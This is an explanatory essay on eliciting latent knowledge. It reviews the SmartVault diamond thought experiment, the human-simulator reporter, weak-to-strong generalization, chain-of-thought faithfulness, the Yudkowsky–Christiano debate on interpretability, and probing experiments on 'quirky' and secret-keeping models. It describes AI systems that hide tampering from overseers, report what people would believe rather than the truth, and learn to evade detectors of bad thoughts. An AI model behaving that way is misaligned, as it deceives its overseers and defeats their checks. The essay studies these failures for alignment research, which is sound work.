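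A natural response is to collect labels for cases like the one in the bottom row of the table. Christiano and colleagues consider increasingly ambitious ways to do this.

The simplest way to distinguish a direct translator from a reporter that simulates the observer is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and plans her tampering around one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anybody used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator can label the case correctly because she planned the tampering. The reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

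Unfortunately, a better simulator also gets it right. It could simulate an observer who patiently checks for all hundred weaknesses. It need not be perfect, because it does worse than the direct translator only when the predictor has detected the tampering, and it can then detect the same tampering with similar effort. An observer with the same concepts could understand anything the operator can do, if she thought of it.

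The strong AI is not limited in this way. It might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, for physical reasons that no person understands. An operator could not have planned such an attack, so she could not have labeled one, and the improved simulator would report that the diamond is safe. Everyone has a concept of a diamond, but the alien concept hides the theft from everybody who could have supplied a correct label.

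People might then try to learn about transistors. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", a term they use broadly to cover reading, arguing and running experiments, and they imagine AI assistants speeding it up. Several proposals aim to make such assistants trustworthy. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Other proposals divide a hard task into smaller parts until a person can check each one. Christiano and colleagues doubt that any of this is ready, but they assume for the sake of argument that it works and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they find. The operator can now plan attacks that use the new physics, and her labels expose any reporter that relies on the old physics.

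The counterexample is called "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, can make any change that improves the predictions, whereas people doing science add only what they can make sense of. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. One example compares a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might well take far more computation to train.

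This argument holds even if people could learn everything the SmartVault AI knows, because a method that takes many times the computing power fails the requirement of competitiveness. A developer who was willing to use that much computing power, or whose rivals had agreed to wait, would have an answer to this counterexample. One could also reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, and just as efficiently. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that somebody might prove this, but that it is unclear how.

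If gradient descent can find accurate pictures of the world, perhaps people should adopt them. A speculative proposal called imitative generalization would do roughly this. It learns to predict what forecasts a person would make after each possible change to their picture of the world (with AI help, since the change may be very large), then searches for the change that yields the best forecasts. With luck, the best change would add some facts about transistors and leave the person's concepts of diamonds and robbers intact. The person could then operate the vault with knowledge as good as the AI's, and label the results.

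But the best description of the world may not include diamonds or robbers. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where a model divides the world into different variables from the ones people use. A person who fully adopted the new variables could predict the video very well and have no idea how to answer a question about the diamond. It might be worse if the search kept the word "diamond" but changed its meaning, since she might not notice and would confidently label thousands of cases by the new meaning.

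### What a mismatch might look like

In the most familiar kind of example, drawn from physics, an AI represents the world only as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider this picture helpful but unlikely. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours. For instance, it might predict long-run social change from principles about how ideas spread that never mention what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as higher or lower. In their view in 2021, researchers looking inside a large language model could recognise some of the structure but also found a lot that they couldn't. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that some of a model's thinking had no short explanation.

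They make the idea precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. Imagine people living in this world who see only one number for each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the count of live cells, and don't know that cells exist. These people use the name D for things that show a steady count of 5 and drift diagonally. They also have names for a few other kinds of object, and they label whatever confuses them "active" or "stable". The AI tracks individual cells and has no variable for D.

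Suppose someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks there for the arrangement of cells that corresponds to a D. The human simulator adds up the living cells in each block, as the people's instruments would, and reports what people would infer from the totals. The two agree whenever the totals are a good guide to whether a D is there. If some other arrangement produced the same totals, the human simulator would report a D that was not there.

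In this toy world the correct translation exists, and anyone who could see both the cells and the objects could write it down. For a real model, nobody can yet say in general what makes a translation correct. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it should go from the model's variables to reality and from there to the person's variables, but they say they have no precise way to specify this.

### Whether honesty generalises from easy questions

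The counterexamples are meant to show only that training could produce the human simulator, not that it would. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe one coherent situation where it fails. The breaker has to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better, but not that the situation is likely. The paper uses this strict standard out of concern that a method tested on today's models could stop working, with little warning, soon after models surpass people. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method could meet the standard.

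How models actually generalise is an empirical matter. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI by putting a weak model in the place of the human overseer. They trained a small model on correct labels for some task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with ideal supervision. They measured success by the share of the gap that the larger model, or student, recovered:

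performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scored 60 percent, the ideally trained model 80 and the student 70, the student would have recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics, students nearly always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent of the gap in some cases where the supervisor was nearly as strong, but almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest models. On the third task, reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

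Simple changes to the training helped, though none helped everywhere. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewarded the student for making confident predictions even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In chess, using a chain of increasingly large models, each supervising the next, helped. On the reward modeling task, the best combination of changes reached 30 to 40 percent, but the researchers needed the correct labels to know when to stop training.

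They also looked for students that learned to imitate their supervisors, as the human simulator does, and found some signs of this. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. When the gap between the models was large, the students' performance often rose at first and then fell as training continued. They note that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, contrary to what one might have feared.

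Later theoretical work supports a cautious reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. It recommends against training the student for too long and concludes that the supervisor needs to generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 99 percent probability should happen about 99 percent of the time. When the output is a number or a distribution, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The owner of the vault is well calibrated while thieves are clumsy, but no longer is once a planner can conceal half of all thefts, and she cannot tell that this has happened.

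These results count in favour of training on easy questions. If a student can learn the intended task despite its supervisor's mistakes, then a reporter might learn that people are asking about the diamond and not about their own beliefs. But the experiments differ from the case of alien concepts in ways that probably made the student's task easier.

The most basic difference is that both models could already handle the concepts involved. The supervisor had learned each task from correct labels, so it partly grasped what its own imperfect labels were meant to teach. Burns and colleagues found on a sample of the language tasks that the largest student models often did about as well after seeing five correct examples as after full training, which suggests that they hardly needed teaching. Burns and colleagues also warn that models may have met many of these tasks in text written by people,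 while superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out because no such text exists. They tried to get around this with a student image model that had learned from pictures without labels. It did much better than AlexNet, the older and weaker image classifier that supervised it, but the categories were still ordinary human ones that AlexNet knew.

The kind of error also matters, since early experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that students generalise better when errors are hard to imitate. A small model's mistakes follow no pattern that a larger model has much reason to know about. But a person's mistakes about concealed thefts follow a very simple pattern, because she always believes the camera. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be excellent at predicting what people will believe, so imitation could be much easier to learn in the real case. Burns and colleagues list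 this among the main reasons their experiment may be too optimistic.

Finally, nobody could calculate the share of the gap recovered for a concept that people lack, because the formula requires correct labels. Even if an overseer saw that her reporter did well on every question she could check, she would still be in the situation described in the top two rows of the table. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore offers some hope for plain questions about hidden events, such as whether the diamond is there, but very little for facts that people could not ask about.

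### Whether written reasoning escapes the problem

If a model writes "replace the camera feed with a recording, then open the door" before it gives its plan, overseers can learn of the theft from its written reasoning. Such reasoning can reveal more than an answer because a network does only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. On a long problem, it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. If developers reward only the final result, training also gives the model no incentive to make its reasoning look good to a reader.

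Training for results alone also gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable. The model could come to use private shorthand, or familiar words in unfamiliar senses, if that worked better. Developers could respond by rewarding reasoning that people find clear and sensible, but then they would be rewarding text for how it seems to people, and the human simulator is very good at producing such text. Tests of reasoning models show that overseers who read the reasoning can catch some misbehaviour that the actions alone would not reveal. However, models sometimes fail to mention a hint that decided their answer, and some write passages that people struggle to follow.

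A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two processes running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. The researchers suggested that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but learned to do arithmetic without such examples. People could understand the real method once it was found, but if it had used an alien concept, Claude's explanation could have sounded just as ordinary.

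Even complete, readable reasoning may not inform an overseer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a plan that includes repeatedly reading one location in a computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and be a first step towards taking control of the camera. In their example, the AI puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent, while a person who sees the same step puts it at 1 percent. The AI could describe the step in plain English, and an overseer could understand every word and still approve the plan.

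## Whether the same argument defeats interpretability

An overseer who can read every word of a plan and still approve the wrong one may do no better when she looks at activations. If she has no concept of the effect that makes the memory reads dangerous, she will not recognise that effect in a list of numbers either. As an argument against interpretability, this worry has three premises:

1. The model holds the knowledge that matters for safety in alien concepts.
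2. Interpretability works by matching a model's internals to concepts that the overseer already has.
3. Where nothing matches, the overseer can read nothing useful.

If all three are true, looking inside the model adds nothing to judging its outputs.

The first two premises are somewhat plausible. Nothing in training requires a network to use human-like concepts, and the knowledge in question may include the model's own goals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that even a simple paperclip maximiser must have paperclips in its picture of the world, so if a system's picture is alien, its goals could be just as hard to read. Many interpretability methods also start from a human concept, as the past-tense probe did.

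Researchers can investigate the first premise by comparing models' concepts with people's. The other two can fail even if the first is true.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on alien thoughts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. The document, which he first posted in June 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He objects that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a network directs its attention don't show whether it is planning to kill us. Better tools could in principle solve that problem, but he argues in item 33 that they would not be enough. He thinks that even if people could see past the numbers in GPT-3, a language model then two years old, they would very likely find "nothing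 that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking".

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* interprets this item as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts. Its author accepts the hypothesis, but thinks that if he gave it up, his views on AI would be basically like Yudkowsky's.

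Yudkowsky offers little argument for item 33 itself, but an example elsewhere on his list suggests one. If you showed people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, they could not tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. He uses the example to explain how a superintelligence might beat people with a strategy they could see but not understand. It applies equally to overseers who study a network's internals. But people in the thirteenth century could have built the machine and felt the cold air, whereas an overseer cannot safely try a plan that may be catastrophic.

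Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability" and thinks this position comes mostly from general intuitions. He agrees that the problem is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, and he would have sympathised with a claim made with moderate confidence. He also argues that anyone predicting the failure of a whole line of research has to consider every way future researchers might carry it out, not just one version.

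Christiano thinks it is very unclear whether AI systems will be alien at all. They might learn much of how to think by predicting people, even if language reflects human thought only shallowly. They might build up most of their scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise. And because they are fast and cheap, they might transform the world well before they understand much of it better than people do. He originally added that they would have made human work on alignment obsolete by then, but withdrew the claim when a commenter objected that this was a high bar. He still thought their contribution might be large compared with people's. The retraction matters because one hope for dealing with alien systems is to get help first from systems that are still familiar, and Christiano now expected that people would have to do more of the work themselves.

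The two men disagree more about what is likely than about what is possible. In a footnote, Christiano lists difficulties from his own report on latent knowledge. One is that when a model is "very complex and alien", learning what a human would say may be faster and simpler than learning the right translation. So he accepts that the pessimist's case could arise, and he spends much of his research on it.

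*AGI Ruin* contains another objection to interpretability, which applies even to familiar concepts. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, they train it partly to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. This is a good reason to use some detectors only for testing. The objection doesn't support premise 3, because it assumes that the detector could detect something useful to begin with.

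### Two bits and a diamond

Premise 3 is easiest to test on a network small enough to write out. Suppose that the vault's predictor stores two bits, a and b. All four combinations are equally common, and the diamond is in the vault exactly when a and b differ. Neither bit means anything to people, and researchers who study a by itself find nothing that it correlates with.

A probe that reads only a is right half the time, no better than a coin, and the same goes for b. A linear probe, the usual kind, answers "there" when w₁a + w₂b + c is greater than 0. The best it can do is three cases out of four, for example by answering "there" whenever at least one of the bits is 1. To get all four right it would need

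c ≤ 0, w₁ + c > 0, w₂ + c > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + c must also be greater than 0, which contradicts the last condition. A nonlinear probe can get every case right by using the formula a + b − 2ab, which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same.

Premise 3 is therefore false as stated. Neither a nor b matches any concept the overseer has, yet with a few labelled examples she can find out whether the diamond is there, without ever learning what the two variables stand for. A pessimist could point out that the combination of a and b does match one of her concepts, the diamond's being there. But this rescues the premise only for models in which no combination of activations she could find matches anything she cares about. We can't conclude that a model is like this just because its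 variables are unfamiliar.

"That she could find" is a real restriction, however. Suppose the diamond were there exactly when an odd number of twenty bits were 1. Any nineteen of the bits would be useless without the other one, and the twenty bits have about a million possible combinations. The answer would be in the activations, but a researcher who trained a probe on a few thousand examples might well conclude that it was not.

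Even with two bits, the overseer has another problem, because the predictor must also compute a bit k for what the camera will show, where 1 means a picture of the diamond. If the camera was always right in training, then "the diamond is there if a and b differ" and "the diamond is there if the camera shows it" fit the labels equally well.

| a | b | k | Where the diamond is | Probe that compares a and b | Probe that reads the camera |
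|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | There | There | There |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | There | There | There |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Gone (concealed theft) | Gone | There |

The training examples cover only the first four rows. Three bits have eight combinations, so the labels leave four open, and 2⁴ = 16 different probes fit every label. Only one of these probes is right regardless of what the camera does. Someone who saw only the picture could not construct that probe, because k is 1 in both the second row and the last. Access to the internals lets her construct it but doesn't show her which of the sixteen it is. This is a small example of the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator.

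Researchers following common practice would choose the wrong option here. Reading k takes one bit and a linear formula, while comparing a with b takes two bits and a nonlinear formula. A researcher who tried the simplest probe first would get a perfect score and probably stop looking.

She can see from the internals that the combination in the last row never occurred in training, which the picture could never show her. She therefore knows that her labels do not determine the answer, even if she has no idea what the combination means.

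### Penalising the wrong reporter

In a passage headed "So are we just stuck now?", Christiano and colleagues observe that even if science is too slow to rediscover what a predictor knows, people can examine the predictor after training. They compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the program, a computer to run it on, and the software that turns it into a video of us walking around and talking. Working out the rules unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but it might take only a few if people could step through the program. The right correspondence between parts of the program and everyday objects might also be obvious once somebody found it.

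If this is right, people can find a correspondence where they had none at first, so an initial failure to recognise anything proves little. But the passage describes a hope. The authors want to explain how people would recognise the right correspondence in any predictor they might face, but cannot. Without such an explanation, overseers searching for a reporter may end up with the human simulator.

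Their next idea is to look for something in the human simulator's computation that training could penalise. In place of the error on the labelled questions alone, training would minimise

error on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters make no errors on the labels, the one with the smaller penalty wins. This uses the network's internals without requiring anybody to understand a single variable, so it already lies outside premise 2.

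A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only while the translation is shorter than a full account of how a person reasons. Developers could shorten the translation by training a separate reporter for each question, which would need only the concepts in that question. But this could still fail for a very large predictor. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of low-level physics, and the question is how many people are in the room. Each layer of description between people and physics, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, may lengthen the translation, while the human simulator stays the same length. Eventually the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator. In the two-bit example, it is simpler from the start, because the imagined person simply believes the camera.

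Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time. To answer even one question, the human simulator must work through everything a person would infer from the video, whereas the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. A bigger predictor may save the translator more work, but it also gives the translator more to look through. With ten trillion variables, almost any question might involve a great many of them. If a person could answer the training questions with moderate effort, the computation the human simulator needs stays fixed as the predictor grows, so the penalty may again favour the simulator. Very hard questions do not necessarily help, since some, such as those that depend on decrypting a message, would be too hard for both reporters. Developers would need questions that require a lot of computation from the simulator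 but little from the translator. In June 2022, Christiano wrote that he knew of no proposal that supplied them.

The third penalty depends on the order in which the predictor computes its variables. It computes the predicted video last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspicious. A direct translator should be able to use earlier variables, such as those that represent the diamond itself. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, and the screen rips some time later. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will ever see the rip. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, as well as for its own. In the two-bit vault, this would favour comparing a with b if the predictor computes k from them.

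The counterexample is a cautious robber who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, the predictor can infer that people will keep believing the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "there" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. Training may select this shortcut if it ever helps, and the reporter will then call the diamond safe after a perfectly concealed theft.

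Christiano and colleagues consider two further penalties. One would penalise a reporter for working with many predictors. A direct translator works with only one, and its answers would become gibberish if somebody rearranged that predictor's internal variables. The human simulator works with many because it needs only the video and the actions. But a reporter could evade the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the intended predictor, and giving nonsense answers otherwise. Memorising the predictor for this check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of countless atoms under a few laws would.

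The other penalty is for inconsistency across cases. If two thefts are almost identical but the tampering is obvious to people in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a person. But training might instead produce a reporter that passes every consistency check people can apply. The paper calls its argument for this "very far from watertight" and suggests that some consistency check might still make honesty the easiest policy.

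These attempts encouraged Christiano and his colleagues. They had first thought the core of the problem was to find any penalty at all that favours the direct translator, but they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. In December 2021 Christiano put the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. None of the penalties is guaranteed to work, but a real predictor may be smaller, more familiar or easier to translate than the ones in the counterexamples.

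### Whether some translation can always fit

A more radical objection is that fitting a translation proves nothing, because people can fit one to any set of labels. With three bits and four labelled combinations, sixteen probes fit. With ten bits there are 1,024 combinations, and if an overseer has labels for a hundred of them, 2⁹²⁴ probes fit, a number with 279 digits. Real networks have thousands of activations, each with many possible values. As long as different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough reporter can reproduce any labels people give it, including false ones.

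The objection also has a version in logic. An interpretation of a language assigns things to its names and properties to its predicates. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language is true under some interpretation, and the proof shows how to construct one. A reporter could similarly link "diamond" to the network's variable for eggs if that made the trainers' answers true. Its answers would be correct under that interpretation, but only the intended interpretation is useful to the overseer, and the trainers' labels fit both.

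Testing on fresh examples rules out most rival translations. A dictionary that links diamonds with eggs by coincidence will soon fail on new cases. But people have to know the answers to the fresh examples, so a probe that tracks what the camera shows still passes. Allowing only simple probes also removes many accidental translations, but it excludes some correct ones, such as the comparison of a with b.

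Altering the activations gives better evidence. Suppose the predictor also forecasts what an auditor will write after opening the vault next week. A researcher takes an ordinary case and flips a. If the forecast report changes from "diamond missing" to "diamond present", the network is probably using the comparison of a with b to keep track of the diamond. If she flips k and only the picture changes, then k represents the picture. This test distinguishes the two probes without any labelled examples of concealed theft. It requires some consequence of the diamond's presence that the network forecasts by a route other than the camera. It also requires the network to respond sensibly to altered activations, which it may not do if the alteration creates a combination that never occurs naturally.

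Another proposal is to interpret a network while it is still training, when it is simpler, and to follow each variable from when it first appears. If a variable emerges just as the network begins training on pictures of cats, that is a clue to what it represents, and the finished network may no longer contain that clue. This is laborious, so its advocates would train a reporter on the work of interpretability experts and have it continue, though the reporter would presumably copy the experts' mistakes too.

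The objection therefore defeats the claim that accuracy on labelled cases proves a translation correct. It has less force when someone also knows how the network computes and uses the variables.

### An overseer with AI assistants

Matching is a fair description of what a labelled probe does, but researchers can also work out how a network's parts fit together. A programmer who recovers an old program's code without its variable names can still discover that v38 is a running total, because the program sets it to zero, adds something to it at each step and prints it at the end. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote after long discussions with Olah, the interpretability researcher similarly thinks a neural network could be turned back into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network.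 Olah reasons that networks do seem to learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every unit could eventually understand them all.

A person reading such code can form a concept she did not have when she started, so premise 2 is too narrow even for an overseer working alone, and an overseer will usually have help. Olah expects models' concepts to become clearer as models approach about human level, then alien as they improve further. Hubinger suggests that this later decline in interpretability is "just an artifact of using a human overseer". With an amplified overseer, meaning a person helped by AI systems, interpretability might keep improving or level off at a high level. If those systems have the model's concepts, the team has them too, in a sense, and premise 2 no longer rules anything out.

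But the assistants have to tell the person what they have found, and an assistant that grasps an alien concept has latent knowledge of its own. If developers trained it by rewarding explanations that people found convincing, the assistant may be a human simulator, just as the first model might have been. Under Hubinger's suggestion, people therefore need some reason to trust the assistant besides the quality of its explanations.

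One such reason could be that the assistant is weaker than the model it examines and simple enough for people to have checked. It could then help them check a slightly stronger assistant, and so on up to the model in question. But each step would have to preserve nearly everything that matters. If each preserved 95 percent, ten steps would preserve only about 60 percent, and the concepts lost would probably be the least familiar ones.

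People could also demand claims that they can test themselves. Christiano thinks that in nearly every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it. An assistant might take weeks to find the comparison of a with b among thousands of activations, but once it has proposed the comparison, a person can flip the bits and look at the forecasts in an afternoon. She doesn't have to trust the assistant or share its concepts. But this works only for claims whose consequences she can observe. If the assistant claims that "this pattern makes the plan dangerous" and she has no concept of what the danger consists in, she may have nothing to check.

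### Probing models trained to answer falsely

Researchers have tried reading the truth from models whose outputs are false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did it without any labels. They took yes-or-no questions and ran a model on each question twice, once with each answer attached. They then looked for a probe whose outputs behaved as truth should, which means that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. If p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to "yes" and p⁻ the probability it gives to "no", training minimises

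(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percent more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

The method is interesting because it needs no labeled examples of truth, but many things besides truth satisfy the formula. For example, a person who believes that the diamond is there also disbelieves that it is gone, so a probe that tracked her beliefs would be just as consistent as one that tracked the truth.

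In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set up a sharper test. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it agrees that 12 + 34 = 56. In another task, it labels a review positive if the review contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of twelve such tasks, which produced 96 models.

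They trained linear probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the answer the model will give are the same. The labels therefore fit a probe for either one, as in the vault example. Then they tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the two answers differ. In the hardest version, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

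The score was the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 0.5. On the hard questions, a probe fitted to Bob's mistaken labels averaged 0.53, and one fitted to correct labels in Alice's contexts averaged 0.87. The best method tested was ordinary logistic regression on pairs of activations like those that Burns, Ye and colleagues used. It reached 0.79, which recovers about 75 percent of the gap, and it recovered 89 percent without the change in difficulty. The label-free probe did worse, recovering 54 percent when fitted to Alice's easy questions and 15 percent when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's.

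The results also depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as on the best layer. This rule resembles the penalty on reading late variables, and it worked here without a solution to the case of the cautious robber.

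Results varied a good deal around these averages. The best method recovered 92 percent of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city lies in, but 40 percent on science questions. Results were better with more capable base models, and somewhat worse when the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead of making a small adjustment. They also tested a detector that was trained only on Alice's easy questions, with no examples of false answers, and that flagged unusual patterns of probe outputs. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95.

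These results refute the claim that looking inside a model adds nothing when its outputs are unreliable. Anyone who relied on the outputs in this experiment would have believed Bob's wrong answers, but the probes mostly gave the correct ones. The results also give some reason to hope that probes will track the truth when the labels fit both the truth and the model's own output, as they did here.

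But every concept in the experiment was a human one. The models had read about cities, sums and reviews in text written by people, and half of the fine-tuning rewarded them for correctly answering the questions that the probes were about. A linear probe could also detect the truth, which it would not be able to do in the two-bit vault. Even the hard questions were only relatively hard, because the researchers needed to know the answers. The experiment therefore tests premise 3 only where a human concept matches the model's, and leaves open what happens without a match. A closer test might use a concept that specialists have and the overseers lack, with the specialists judging the results. Mallen and colleagues mention an existing approach of this kind, called sandwiching, in which experts judge how well less capable people supervise a model.

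Later work has mostly kept to human concepts. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced the Alice and Bob experiments on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a running summary. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports tests on models that had learned a secret and would not state it. Auditors were better at guessing the secret when they had information from the model's internals, and lists of words read off the activations helped them more than descriptions of the features found by a sparse autoencoder.

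The internal methods helped less when the auditors asked about the secret directly. A probe can read only what the model is computing at the time, whether or not the concept is alien. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. Writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue worked better, and this needs no access to the activations. Some of the training also biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good in one test.

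More recent methods give answers in ordinary language. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a separate decoder to interpret activations. Its own method instead trains a second persona inside the same model, with direct access to the model's internal states. It cites evidence that a model explains its own computations better than other models do. All these systems are reporters in the sense of the vault example. A persona that shares the model's alien concepts can still learn to answer as a person would, to the extent that developers train these systems on questions whose answers people know.

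## Whether capable models come to share human concepts

People can use probes to read some human concepts from a model even when its outputs are false. How much this helps an overseer depends on how many of a capable model's concepts are human. If models come to share people's concepts as they improve, the pessimist's first premise fails, and overseers may rarely encounter alien concepts. But the success of today's probes is a poor guide to later systems if models move away from human concepts as they improve.

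### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, from 2019, includes a graph of how Olah expects interpretability to change as models get stronger. The simplest models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for instance, each coefficient shows how much the prediction changes when one input changes. Larger models are harder to interpret, and Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones that only roughly match them. A small image classifier with no room for a "dog" unit might instead have one that responds to brown fur and brown carpets alike. Models with more capacity have room for the proper concepts, so he expects interpretability to rise again until about human level. Beyond that, he expects models to move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts", making them harder to interpret again.

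Each part of the curve makes a different prediction.

| Part of the curve | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability falls as models outgrow the simplest kind | Giving a small network more capacity for the same task makes its concepts clearer | Cramped networks have concepts as clear as those of roomier ones |
| It rises towards human level | People get better at predicting what parts of a network respond to as networks get more accurate | People do no better, or do better only on the networks for which researchers designed their tools |
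| It falls again beyond human level | Superhuman systems have features with precise, consistent effects that experts recognise only after long study | Experts recognise the features quickly, or find that they are jumbles of familiar concepts |

Olah's evidence for the rise was that he found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. He had little evidence for the second fall. When a commenter on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would sit on the graph, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could understand them with effort. He had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from ordinary vision models. He expected the downward slope to consist of alien concepts that are extremely useful once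 learned but take more and more work to learn.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, objected that a network could use concepts that are easy to understand and still be hard to interpret. People's own concepts are easy for people to understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of brains. Filan also pointed out that Go players had learned a good deal from the moves and win estimates of strong programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had obtained by looking inside one. (Researchers have since had some success of this kind in chess.)

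A system may also be far above human level at Go or at predicting protein structures and below it at something else, so it could sit on different parts of the curve for different subjects.

### Natural abstractions and a theorem about translation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, conjectures that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, a short summary usually captures nearly everything about a system that matters at a distance, and people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. For a gas in a closed container, temperature is such a summary. It helps predict what is happening at the other end of the container, whereas almost none of the detail in a full list of the molecules' positions and velocities does. If the hypothesis is right, a capable model would have concepts such as temperature because the structure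 of the world makes them useful, whether or not it learned from human writing.

The hypothesis is partly empirical, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about one piece of it. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, called latents, and Alice's may look nothing like Bob's. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's latents, meaning that anyone who knew the values of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

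Alice can be sure if her latent meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which requires the latent to account for everything the two observations have to do with each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

In words, someone who already knows Λ learns nothing about X₂ by looking at X₁. The other condition is redundancy, which requires each observation to be enough to determine the latent without the other:

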